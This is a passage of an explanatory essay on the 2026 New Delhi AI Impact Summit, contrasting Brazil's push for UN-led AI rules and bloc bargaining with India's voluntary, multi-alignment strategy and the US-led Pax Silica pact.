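# Global South coalition-building and Brazil's agenda at the 2026 New Delhi AI summit

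## The summit and the terms of the dispute

The India AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. It was the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023, and the first in a developing country. Heads of government, ministers, company executives and researchers discussed how poorer countries could benefit more from AI and who should write the rules for it. About 90 governments and organisations endorsed the resulting New Delhi Declaration, a non-binding text.

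On Thursday 19 February Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the leaders' session that the United Nations should lead on AI. He also attacked big tech, the few, mostly American, companies that dominate cloud computing, online platforms and AI models. His office used a line from the speech as the headline of *Mission to India* (Planalto, 2026): "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination." On Friday India joined Pax Silica, a US-led agreement on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the American ambassador called it "the coalition that will define the 21st century economic and technological order". The summit declaration came out late on Saturday, a day later than most people expected, with Brazil among its endorsers. *How Brazil's AI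 Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) points out that the text contains neither the word "multilateralism" nor any reference to the UN.

Those three days alone look like a defeat for Brazil, but Brazil also signed agreements with India that week, and many other developing countries had come to New Delhi for something other than UN rules. Judging the result requires knowing what kind of meeting this was and what participants meant by a few terms they used constantly, but not always in the same sense.

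### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summits have no underlying treaty or fixed membership. Each host picks the theme, sends the invitations and steers the closing text, which largely explains why the subject changed so much in 27 months.

The Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 was a closed event about the dangers of "frontier" AI, the most capable models at the time. Countries and companies agreed there that governments should test new models before release, and several governments set up AI safety institutes to do it. Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. In Seoul, governments linked the institutes into a network, and sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments.

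The summit series changed direction in Paris in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, chaired the meeting together, and its statement dealt with sustainability, human rights and access to infrastructure. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government wanted more on national security and more clarity about global governance, while the American vice-president complained of excessive European regulation. Within months both countries had renamed their safety institutes, dropping the word "safety".

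India took the change further. In January 2026 its ambassador in Brasília told Brazilian officials and business people that the earlier summits had mostly concerned the existential risks of advanced models, whereas this one would focus on "Demonstrable Outcomes and Global South Inclusion" (Bhatia, 2026, *Message from Ambassador of India to Brazil, Shri Dinesh Bhatia*). The organisers arranged the work under three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups, on subjects ranging from job training to AI's energy use. Thirteen AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the Indian company Sarvam AI, signed new voluntary commitments to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test those systems better in neglected languages.

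*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from the four closing texts, which the table below uses.

| Summit | Endorsed by | References to "AI safety" | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Brazil, India, China, Russia, South Africa |
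| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 92 countries, the EU and a UN farm-finance agency | 0 | No major AI power |

Declarations with less substance probably attract more signatories, but the table is limited evidence for this because Bletchley was small by design. Word counts are also a rough measure. One of India's working groups, titled "Safe and Trusted AI", proposed a shared library of testing tools for developing countries; the corresponding heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI". Delegates also kept talking about safety, though little of this reached the official outcome. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, that delegates discussed risks in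 the corridors "with greater urgency than ever".

The reported number of endorsers also changed over time. Indian state radio reported 88 on the evening of 21 February. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 names, including Brazil and Indonesia but not Uganda or Ghana. Singh and colleagues, writing in April, give 92 countries plus two organisations in one essay and a total of "over ninety-two" in another.

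### Who came, and who mostly did not

Singh and colleagues put attendance at the summit at about 600,000, with delegations from more than 100 countries, 22 heads of state or government and over 300 exhibitors. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000. Neither account explains its figure. Both figures are far higher than attendance at the earlier summits because India had opened the exhibition to the public. Most visitors came for the stands and talks, while a much smaller group conducted diplomacy behind a security cordon. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, thought the event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting.

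Besides Modi and Lula, the leaders of France, Spain, Bolivia, Mauritius and Sri Lanka attended, along with the UN secretary-general, António Guterres. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended. Neither the United States nor China sent its head of state. The most senior American was Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

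China had a limited presence at the summit. India had formally invited Beijing, and Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, addressed the plenary. He presented President Xi Jinping's plan for governing AI, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). A year earlier, however, Xi had sent a vice-premier to Paris as his special representative, according to *China pursues AI to benefit all* (Cao, 2025). Perrigo described China as "all but absent" from New Delhi. The summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year, the country's biggest holiday, and India and China are also strategic rivals whose relations had only recently begun to thaw. It is hard to tell from outside how much each factor mattered. China still endorsed the declaration, but its limited presence left American officials and companies with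 little competition when they pitched their technology to governments worried about depending on it.

### Global South, compute, digital sovereignty

Those governments mostly belonged to the Global South, a loose political name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. The name has little to do with the equator (India lies entirely north of it), and nobody keeps a membership list. According to Bhatia, these countries are short of computing power, talent, data and money. The shortage is worse in some than in others, and a good part of the disagreement in New Delhi follows from that.

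The shortage that came up most was of compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. According to Nolan, the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. India is one of the better-equipped developing countries but is still far behind. It produces nearly 20% of the world's data but has around 3% of the world's data-centre capacity, Singh and colleagues report. Modi told the leaders' session that India's national AI programme had 38,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computation, and would add 24,000 within six months. Even this is a remote ambition for a country without a reliable electricity supply. Lula told the same session that, on current estimates, 660 million people will still lack electricity in 2030.

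Digital sovereignty is the vaguest of the three terms. Here it means a country's ability to decide how the data, infrastructure and AI systems it depends on are built, run and governed. Almost everyone in New Delhi supported it, but not everyone meant the same thing by it. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as national control over data, compute and culture in place of "imported black-box models". Kratsios, whose speech Perrigo quotes, took nearly the opposite view. He considered a country sovereign if it was "owning and using best-in-class technology" to its people's advantage, and he had American technology in mind.

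Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, suggested what may be the most useful test when he asked who holds the "turn-on and turn-off button". A ministry can run its own services on imported chips that it owns, but a foreign supplier may still be able to cut off the updates, the spare parts or the model itself. Kratsios's definition leaves that problem largely unsolved, but almost no country can achieve total independence. Brookings, drawing on a study with the Centre for European Policy Studies, argues for "managed interdependence", in which a country works out where it depends on outsiders, fixes the dependencies it can, and spreads the rest across several suppliers. That is sensible advice for a country with some bargaining power, but less useful to one that only a single supplier wants to serve.

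### Who gets a seat

Lula's complaint about New Delhi's direction also concerned procedure. Multilateral governance is rule-making by states on formally equal terms, usually through the UN. In the UN General Assembly, for example, each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly had already called a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for July 2026 in Geneva, and Guterres told the summit that the Dialogue "will give every country a voice" (IANS, *Holding AI summit in India has special meaning for shaping its future*, 2026). But Assembly resolutions are generally recommendations, and binding rules need a treaty, which any state can decline to join.

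Multistakeholder governance means that states share decisions with companies, civil society and technical bodies. The standard example is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names. Businesses, engineers, user groups and academics help make its policies. Governments advise its board through their own committee but cannot overrule it.

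Companies have no vote in the UN General Assembly, but at ICANN one prevailed over Brazil's objections. In 2012 the retailer Amazon applied to ICANN for the domain ending ".amazon". Brazil and Peru objected, ICANN's committee of governments advised against it, and the board rejected the application in 2014. Amazon appealed to an independent panel and won, and in 2019 the board let the application proceed despite protests from the countries of the Amazon region.

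Many developing countries prefer the UN, reasonably, because they are the majority there. In a multistakeholder forum, a large company can send specialists to every working group, while a small ministry may have one official covering the whole subject. Apar Gupta, an Indian digital-rights lawyer whom Dias quotes, objected that the New Delhi summit's structure "grants multinational corporations parity with sovereign governments", and the organisers kept civil society out of the room where chief executives met heads of state. These are fair criticisms of the summit but weaker ones of the multistakeholder idea, because a meeting of only governments and companies leaves out half the stakeholders the idea is meant to include.

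The other side argues that companies hold most of the compute, models and skilled staff, so a forum without them cannot commit those resources. It adds that the American government refuses to accept UN rules on AI but will sign voluntary texts, and that citizens whose own government ignores them may get a better hearing where civil society has its own seat. *Global AI Governance*, by the Brazilian digital-rights group Data Privacy Brasil, combines the two positions, expressing hope for a stronger UN process with "truly multistakeholder participation on equal footing".

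The two countries' positions are also less settled than their speeches in February suggested. In 2011 India proposed a UN committee of 50 states to oversee internet policy, but in 2015 it endorsed the multistakeholder model. In 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference in São Paulo on the future of internet governance where companies and campaigners took part alongside governments. Each country seems to have backed whichever arrangement promised it more influence at the time.

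### Three strategies

Much the same calculation lies behind the three strategies that developing countries brought to New Delhi.

Brazil wanted rules made at the UN, and in the full version of this strategy the rules bind companies as well as states. The strategy uses the Global South's large number of votes, but it lacks leverage. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, told Perrigo that production of frontier systems is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that "there isn't any forcing function to coordinate any global conversation". A UN majority would not give these countries chips, and the United States, which has most of them, has already said no to UN rules.

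India preferred voluntary cooperation and working ties with every major power. This let it collect American, Chinese and Russian endorsements for its declaration and join a US-led supply-chain pact in the same week. The approach encourages broad participation and brings in investment, but it requires very little of the strongest countries. A country a tenth of India's size might not be able to do the same, because it could not offer a market of 1.4 billion potential customers.

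Others put practical help first, meaning access to compute, usable data in their own languages and people trained to work with both. Indonesia, Uganda and Ghana are the cases to watch, but Guyana's president made the plainest statement at the leaders' session. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), he asked for ways to make policymakers in low-capacity countries aware of AI, and for direct assistance from countries further ahead. A government in that position may support UN rules in principle and still take the first decent offer of servers and training, including from the companies Lula was attacking.

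## Brazil's case for rules made at the United Nations

Lula made that attack in the leaders' session on 19 February, in a speech about what companies do with data and algorithms. At a press conference three days later, he turned to bargaining power and explained why he thought developing countries had to act together. Brazil's case for UN rules needs both arguments, though the one about bargaining is weaker.

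### The speech of 19 February

Lula compared AI with aviation, atomic energy, genetic engineering and the space race. IANS's *Digital world returns to its homeland* (2026) quotes him as saying that such technologies "can multiply collective well-being or cast shadows upon it". Two of the examples give his case some support. A UN agency sets safety standards for civil aviation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which works alongside the UN, inspects nuclear sites. But both agencies exist largely because the United States wanted them. It convened the 1944 conference that led to the aviation agency, and President Eisenhower proposed the nuclear one in 1953. Brazil wants UN rules on AI over American objections, and neither precedent shows that this can work.

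Lula's main complaint was that a handful of conglomerates was appropriating the data that Brazil's citizens, companies and public bodies produce, "without equivalent return in value generation and income in our territories", in Dias's translation. Brazilians' posts, searches and photographs help a foreign company improve a product. The profits and most of the skilled jobs arise abroad, and Brazil then pays for the product. Lula reasoned in much the same way about mining in Planalto's *President Lula’s press statement and press conference in New Delhi*. Brazil spent years exporting iron ore and buying back manufactured goods, and he insists that rare earths and other critical minerals must be processed at home.

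The comparison is only partly right. Ore leaves the country for good, but copying data leaves the original in place, and users get free email, maps and translation in return. It is hard to say whether that return is "equivalent", because a country's data has no market price. Lula has a stronger argument about the work of writers and musicians, which has a price and which AI companies have often used for training without paying. He named the creative industries, privacy and human rights among the things that regulation of big tech should protect, according to Asianet Newsable's *Lula calls for global AI governance to prevent deepening inequalities*.

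Lula's line about "domination" was longer than the version in his office's headline. The full line referred to the few who control "the algorithms and digital infrastructures", which are two problems that need different remedies. A government can order a platform to explain or change the algorithm that ranks its users' posts, but it can't create a data centre through regulation. Lula also mentioned some 2.6 billion people who have no internet access, according to Video Highlight's *Lula participa de sessão plenária de cúpula sobre impacto da Inteligência Artificial*, and for them the lack of infrastructure is surely the more urgent problem. Unless they came with funding, UN rules would do much more about algorithms than about infrastructure.

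Lula had experience with election falsehoods. In January 2023, supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace after months of false claims about voting machines. Brazilians were due to choose a president again in October 2026. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported before the trip that Lula's speech would cover false news, discrimination by algorithms and the weakening of elections, and in New Delhi he warned that AI-made falsehoods could distort the vote.

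Brazil can make some AI rules without the UN. Its electoral court banned deepfakes, AI-made imitations of real people, from campaigns in 2024 on its own authority. But Brazil risks retaliation when it enforces its rules against American platforms. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, and one of his stated reasons was that Brazilian judges had given orders to American social media companies. If 100 countries applied the same rule, Washington would find it much more expensive to punish them all than to punish Brazil alone. This seems the best reason for common rules, and it holds even if the United States never accepts them. It does depend on the other countries continuing to enforce the rule after the first threat.

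Lula acknowledged that governments already had other places to discuss AI. He mentioned China's proposed organisation for AI cooperation, aimed at developing countries, and the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which Canada and France started while chairing the G7 group of rich democracies. In his view, neither could replace "the universality of the United Nations", reported ANBA, a Brazilian-Arab news agency. The Partnership had 44 members by 2024, including Brazil and India but not China, and the United States is unlikely to join a body that China founds and hosts. For a government that trades heavily with both countries, choosing either forum looks like taking a side.

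Including every country also has a drawback, because the more countries negotiate a text, the more of them can weaken it. Lula himself criticises the UN, telling reporters on 22 February that it "can produce excellent diagnoses, but it lacks the remedy". He wants to fix this by reforming the Security Council, with permanent seats for Africa, Latin America and India. That may be fair, but it would do little for AI rules, because the General Assembly created the UN's new AI Dialogue, and Brazil and India already have the same vote there as every other country.

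### From the G20 to BRICS

Most of the speech repeated what Brazil had said before. Brazil chaired the G20, a forum of the largest economies, in 2024 and put digital inclusion and AI governance high on its agenda. Four of the forum's outside advisory groups (for civil society, labour, think tanks and women) issued a joint declaration on AI, as Data Privacy Brasil's *What to expect from the India AI Impact Summit* records. But the G20 works by consensus and the United States is a member, so Brazil could get only what Washington would accept.

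In 2025 Brazil chaired BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that does not include the United States. On 6 July, in Rio de Janeiro, the group's leaders adopted a separate statement on AI governance. MLex's *BRICS leaders call for global efforts for AI governance at Rio summit* (2025) notes that the topic had never before been a significant part of the group's agenda. The statement mainly called for global governance "with the United Nations at its core".

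Much of the rest concerns access and national control. According to D'Auria's official summary, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, every country has the right to benefit from, develop and use AI, whatever its level of development. Under the heading of digital sovereignty, the leaders said that each country should be able to set its own regulations, build up research, pursue technological autonomy, protect data and stimulate its digital economy. They also wanted investment in infrastructure and local talent. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) highlights their request for open-source AI and worldwide sharing of technology and knowledge. Open-source software suits a country worried about dependence because its engineers can run, inspect and change the software without asking the supplier, provided they have the compute.

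The statement also argued for one forum instead of many because a proliferation of governance initiatives "may aggravate existing asymmetries and the legitimacy gap". This is plausible, since small ministries cannot staff every initiative and a large country can press its position hardest in whichever one suits it.

The statement is weak as a common platform because its demands are hard to reconcile. It calls for UN rules, which are supposed to apply to every country, but also for each country's right to its own regulatory framework, which covers China's censorship of chatbots as well as Brazil's protection of journalists. The text could satisfy all eleven members partly because each could interpret it as supporting its own policy.

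India was one of the eleven countries that signed the BRICS statement in Rio. Seven months later it hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration left out the UN. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit* contrasts Lula's speech, which kept to the agenda of the BRICS statement, with Modi's posture on global governance. India apparently did not feel that signing the statement committed it to much, which is a bad sign for anyone who hopes to negotiate alongside it.

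### Bargaining as a bloc

On 22 February a reporter asked Lula whether middle powers such as Brazil, India, Canada and Australia had learned from American tariffs to work together. He answered by drawing on his days as a trade union leader. A worker who negotiates alone with a company loses, he said, and a small country that negotiates alone with a larger one "almost always" gets a bad agreement. At the factory gate he used to break a single stick in front of the crowd, then show that he could not break a bundle. He argues that developing countries should form blocs and negotiate jointly, which he sees as the purpose of multilateralism.

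The story leaves out that a company gives way to a union because it needs the work done and the union can stop enough people from doing it. A bloc of countries likewise has to control something that the other side needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. OPEC's members controlled such a resource, oil, in the 1970s. The European Union controls access to 450 million fairly rich customers, and companies usually adapt to its consumer laws because they do not want to lose them. A hundred countries that together have little an AI company wants will still get a poor deal, even if they negotiate jointly.

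Brazil does have something to bargain with. It has the world's second-largest reserves of critical minerals, Dias reports, and it is the second- or third-largest user of ChatGPT, depending on the measure, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Lula diz que IA é um monstro que vai fugir do controle* (2026). The minerals probably give it more leverage. A government can withhold export licences at some cost to its mining companies, but cutting off ChatGPT would punish millions of its own voters. It could more credibly attach conditions to the service, as the EU does, and a group of countries that attached the same conditions would be harder to ignore.

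The bloc then has to keep its members, and the large ones are the hardest to keep. Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries together can win concessions worth 100 from a supplier and share them equally, while the largest could get 20 by negotiating alone. It will leave if its share is only 10. The other nine can keep it by offering 21, which leaves them 79, or just under 9 each. They should accept that if they would win less than 79 without it, which is very likely. A bloc can therefore survive a tempting outside offer only if its members can give the largest a big enough share to stay, or have rules that stop it from leaving.

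Mercosur, the South American customs union, had such a rule when it negotiated its trade agreement with the EU, Lula's own example of success. In 2000 its members agreed to negotiate tariff deals with outsiders only as a group, which made it hard for the Europeans to strike a separate deal with one of them. Uruguay has complained about this for years and has tried to get its own deal with China. Lula wanted to finish the EU agreement while Brazil held Mercosur's presidency in the second half of 2025, but the two sides signed only in January 2026. By his count the negotiations took 26 years, far longer than developing countries have if they want a say over AI.

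BRICS has no rule of this kind, and India has had attractive offers. By the time of Lula's visit it had made its own trade deal with the United States, and it joined Pax Silica two days before his press conference. Lula said he had not gone into detail with Modi about the American deal: "That is his matter, just as the agreements we sign are my responsibility." He added that he had come to New Delhi to discuss convergence. This was sensible diplomacy, and it probably helped him get the agreements he signed there. But a union would be weak if its leader treated members' private deals with management as their own business, so a believer in collective bargaining might have raised the matter with Modi.

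It is less clear that India gained much on tariffs by going first. The American Supreme Court had just ruled against Trump's tariffs, and Lula told reporters that the rate now appeared to be 15% for everyone, after 40% or 50% for some countries. He was "relieved" that Brazil had not rushed into an agreement. He had reason to be, but Brazil owed the change to an American court, and no bloc played a part. His account of the earlier talks does not support his theory either. He said that three of his senior ministers made no progress with Washington, and that the talks began to advance only when he spoke to Trump himself. Brazil negotiated alone with a superpower and seems to have done fairly well.

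The argument works better for small countries, whose presidents cannot expect to change much with a phone call. These countries gain the most from a bloc but are the least able to wait for one. Unions facing this problem use strike funds so that members can afford to refuse a bad offer. The nearest equivalent here would be the BRICS development bank, which Lula mentioned with pride at the press conference. If it financed servers and training on decent terms, a poor government could turn down a worse offer from a technology company. Without something like that, a poor government that held out for better terms would have to do without the servers and training.

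### The programme at home

In Brazil, the government has found it easier to plan spending on AI than to regulate it. The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan for 2024 to 2028 sets aside 23 billion reais (about $4.4 billion) in public investment over four years, the science minister, Luciana Santos, told a panel in New Delhi (Udaya News, *Brazil unveils AI strategy focused on social inclusion, digital sovereignty*, 2026). The government presented the plan in 2024 but published the final version in 2025, which is why Lula dated it to 2025 in his speech. About 13.8 billion reais goes to business innovation, 5.8 billion to infrastructure, including a new supercomputer, and 1.8 billion to public services.

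This is a large sum for a developing country, but a modest one for the companies whose power Lula wants to limit. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would invest 14.7 billion reais in Brazil over three years, almost as much per year as the whole national plan provides.

The AI bill has moved slowly. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, and in February 2026 Lula was still describing it as a framework "under discussion in the National Congress". The bill would sort AI systems by risk, ban a few uses, put duties on whoever develops or deploys high-risk systems, and make companies pay for the copyrighted works they train on. To get it passed, senators took the recommendation algorithms of social networks off the high-risk list, so the bill mostly exempts the systems Lula blames for political radicalisation.

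The government sent Congress a separate bill on digital markets in September 2025. Competition authorities normally have to prove an abuse after it happens, which can take years, and by then the smaller rival has often left the market. Under this bill, a new unit in Brazil's competition authority would name the largest platforms in advance and give each one specific obligations, such as how it must treat businesses that depend on it.

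Big tech has worked hard to stop such laws. Agência Pública's *The block party* (2025) presents an investigation by the news site Núcleo, which identified 75 government-relations professionals working for 15 large technology companies and concluded that their lobbying had repeatedly blocked regulation in Congress. But many conservative legislators regard platform regulation as censorship and would have voted against it anyway, so it is hard to say how many votes the lobbyists changed. The companies also lost some fights in 2025, when the Supreme Court widened platforms' liability for illegal posts and Congress passed a law to protect children online.

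The stalled bills give the government another reason to want international rules, since its allies in Congress could cite an agreed UN standard. But they also make Brazil a less convincing advocate, because it was asking the world to adopt rules that its own Congress had not yet passed. European officials who argue for regulating AI can at least cite a statute.

### Google and the charge of inconsistency

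On the day of the speech Lula also met Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Dias places the meeting after the speech and IANS places it earlier in the day, but the order hardly affects the complaint that Lula denounced big tech in public and courted it in private. According to his own post on X, Pichai talked about Google's investments in Brazil, its new engineering centre in São Paulo and its partnerships with the public sector. Lula presented the AI plan and his plan to attract investment in data centres. He also raised the risks of AI for women and girls and the bill's protections for creative work, so he voiced his criticisms in the meeting too. The two then posed for the presidency's official photographer.

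Dias adds, citing a 2025 study, that Brazilian public bodies spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. The study is probably *Contratos, Códigos e Controle* ("Contracts, Codes and Control") by Silva, Rocha and colleagues (2025), from a research group on technology in public management at the University of São Paulo. The spending averages about $57 million a year, roughly a twentieth of the AI plan's annual budget. That is not excessive for a country of more than 200 million people, and it does not by itself show dependence, since a ministry can replace an email service in a year or two.

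The data the state keeps on foreign systems matters more than the amount it pays for them. Congresso em Foco's *Soberania nacional e a política de data centers no Brasil* describes a dispute over contracts between Serpro, the federal government's own data-processing company, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Huawei. Critics, especially in universities, say Brazil is losing its autonomy by using these companies' systems for critical government data. Serpro usually responds that it runs the foreign technology in its own data centres, so the data stays in Brazil under public control. Even with this arrangement, the supplier still controls the off button that Mistral's Arthur Mensch asked about.

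The government does not seem to have answered the procurement study directly. The nearest thing to a reply is in its purchasing rules. The *Catálogo de Produtos e Serviços Google*, issued in December 2025 by the Ministério da Gestão e Inovação em Serviços Públicos, which is in charge of federal purchasing, states that no federal, state or municipal body is obliged to buy anything from Google. A body that wants to buy must first study its needs and consider alternatives. On paper, this is a fair answer to the suggestion that the state has tied itself to one company. In practice, its effect depends on how seriously officials assess their needs and the alternatives, and an office whose staff and files are already on Google's systems will tend to find that Google suits it best.

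The catalogue is also a small example of what Lula recommends to other countries. Thousands of public bodies can buy on terms the federal government negotiated once, so a small town does not have to bargain with Google alone.

It is also not hypocritical to regulate a company and do business with it, as governments routinely do. Lula said in New Delhi that Brazil "does not have commercial preferences" and will deal with anyone if both sides gain. The charge of inconsistency is stronger against his argument for blocs. In September 2025, on the day it sent Congress the digital markets bill, his government offered tax relief on data-centre equipment to investors who used clean energy and reserved a tenth of their capacity for the Brazilian market. Those conditions are reasonable, but Brazil set them alone. India and Chile also want data centres, and a company choosing among the three can ask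 each to improve on the others' terms. Agreeing on common minimum conditions for data centres would be a modest test of Lula's idea and would not require American consent.

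## India's case for voluntary cooperation and ties with every major power

India wants those data centres as well. Its budget of 1 February 2026 offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from data centres in India. The main condition is that they sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller. A government that expects to win this investment has little reason to agree terms with competing countries beforehand. Much of what India did in New Delhi followed from that expectation, and from a belief that countries gain more from using AI widely than from building it.

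### Using AI before building it

India's national AI programme has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years, which would pay for only a small part of one of the largest AI data centres. India would very probably lose a race to train the most capable model. Its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that models of 20 to 50 billion parameters can do about 95% of the work. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model of that size runs on a handful of chips. The 95% is a guess, and the other 5% may include some of the most valuable work, such as scientific research. But India has a great many clinics, and one that wants its notes translated from Tamil can manage without a frontier model.

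The plan for reaching them relies on digital public infrastructure, meaning state-backed identity, payment and data systems that any company or public office can build on. India has gone further with this than almost any other country. Aadhaar, a twelve-digit number tied to fingerprints and iris scans, covers nearly the whole population. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets customers of different banks pay each other by phone within seconds, and it carries around 20 billion payments a month. A newer system shares people's bank records with lenders if they consent.

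Suppose a farmer asks by voice, in Marathi, for a crop subsidy. Aadhaar can confirm the farmer's identity, a state database can supply the land record, and UPI can deliver the money. The AI model only has to interpret the request and fill in the form. The state controls the rest, so it can replace the model's supplier without rebuilding the service. Brookings calls India's strategy pragmatic and effective for roughly this reason: India wants public services that work across its 22 official languages, and is not trying to make every component itself. The ability to switch suppliers is also a fairly good answer to Arthur Mensch's question about the off button, at least where a second supplier is available.

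UPI shows how much the approach protects a country from foreign companies. Two apps, PhonePe (mostly owned by Walmart) and Google Pay, handle about four fifths of the payments. In 2020 the body that runs UPI announced that no app could have more than 30% of the traffic, but it has repeatedly postponed the limit because enforcing it would mean turning away users. Still, India is in a better position than most countries are with their payment cards, because both apps follow Indian rules and a dissatisfied customer can switch to another app in minutes.

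India can also share these systems with other developing countries without a vote at the UN. The Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have all used identity software from an open-source project in Bangalore. Governments that copy Aadhaar may also copy its failures. Fingerprint readers often fail to recognise people whose hands are worn from manual labour, and some Indians have lost food rations as a result. Brazil needs less help than most developing countries because its central bank launched Pix, an instant payment system much like UPI, in 2020. In 2025, American trade officials opened an investigation of Brazil that covered electronic payments.

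Foreign companies supply most of the capital. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion for an AI centre in the state of Andhra Pradesh, Microsoft announced $17.5 billion for India, and Amazon announced $35 billion across all its Indian businesses by 2030. Each pledge is more than ten times the budget of the national AI programme. The companies will own what they build, as Lula would point out, but India is betting that data centres on its soil, under its law and staffed by its engineers, are worth having anyway.

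The same thinking explains the loose declaration. The United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, and it would probably have refused again if the text had included obligations or a leading role for the UN. Brookings reads the American signature in New Delhi as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global rules. One can object that signing a text with no obligations means little, but India did not have the option of binding rules that included the United States.

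### Keeping every door open

India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, argued in his 2020 book *The India Way* that India should engage America, manage China, cultivate Europe and reassure Russia. His government was pursuing this wider strategy around the time of the summit. It received Vladimir Putin in December 2025, concluded trade talks with the European Union in January 2026, and reached an interim trade deal with the United States in February.

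India's relations with the United States had gone badly until then. In August 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. Washington left India out when it launched Pax Silica in December, and the Indian opposition attacked Modi over the exclusion. Raja Mohan (2026) argues in *India and the United States* that joining the pact two months later helped renew the technology relationship "after the turbulence of 2025". The United States also needed India. ISAS (2026), the Singapore institute that published his brief, says India's engineers, data and large market make it indispensable to Washington. In July 2025 Trump had ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of an "American AI stack", from chips and servers to models and applications, a plan that needs big customers.

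Membership also gives India a say in what the group does next. An expert quoted in Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) called joining a chance for Delhi to help shape the global AI order. Brazil wants developing countries to have that influence too, but through a forum where all of them have a vote.

### What Pax Silica members undertake

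Four texts with similar names have come out of the American effort, and commentators sometimes treat them as one.

| Text | Date | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 at first, 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains for AI |
| US–India AI Opportunity Partnership | 20 February 2026 | United States and India | Addendum to the declaration for the two countries |
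| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity | 25 June 2026 | 35 countries | Access to AI and light regulation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 15 November 2026 | 10 countries, including India | Protecting technology and infrastructure |

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about a page and a half long and contains no deadlines, budget or penalties. Its signatories mostly "recognize", "believe" and "encourage". They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and respond to "non-market practices", overcapacity and dumping, terms diplomats use to criticize Chinese industrial policy without naming China. They intend to tighten the screening of foreign investment and to build "trusted" networks and data centres. They also see a need to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" on sensitive technology. The word "respective" matters a good deal to India because it lets each member keep its own export controls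 instead of having to adopt the American ones.

In return, members "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This commits them only to try, so no member can use it to demand chips.

The pact's text mentions semiconductors only once (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), although many commentators had described the pact as a chip club whose members could squeeze outsiders. Carnegie sees it as the "front-end" of the effort to sell the American technology stack. On that reading, a country like Brazil would be a potential customer rather than an outsider to be denied chips.

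The US offer so far looks more like a sales campaign. James Görgen, a Brazilian public-policy specialist, writes in CircleID's *AI* that the State Department has advertised a "concierge service" for buying chips. He describes American diplomats working as business agents for allied countries that want advanced semiconductors. This could help when every manufacturer has a waiting list and a ministry does not know whom to call. But the Commerce Department issues export licences and manufacturers decide whom to supply first, so diplomats can help with an order but can't guarantee it.

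Washington presented a broader set of offers at the summit, under Trump's export programme. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes them as a way to give allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies". According to Brookings, a partner country's leading AI companies could join a package built on American chips and cloud services, while sensitive data stays in that country. For instance, an Indian company such as Sarvam AI might supply the language model and Nvidia the chips. Volunteers from a new branch of the Peace Corps would help install the systems, and several American agencies would lend money to buy them.

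Pax Silica has less public money behind it than its name suggests. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million of foreign aid into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from the records how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also proposed spending up to $50 million on a system that would use AI to check cargo in Panama. Google's single investment in Andhra Pradesh is fifty times the two sums combined.

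### Who belongs

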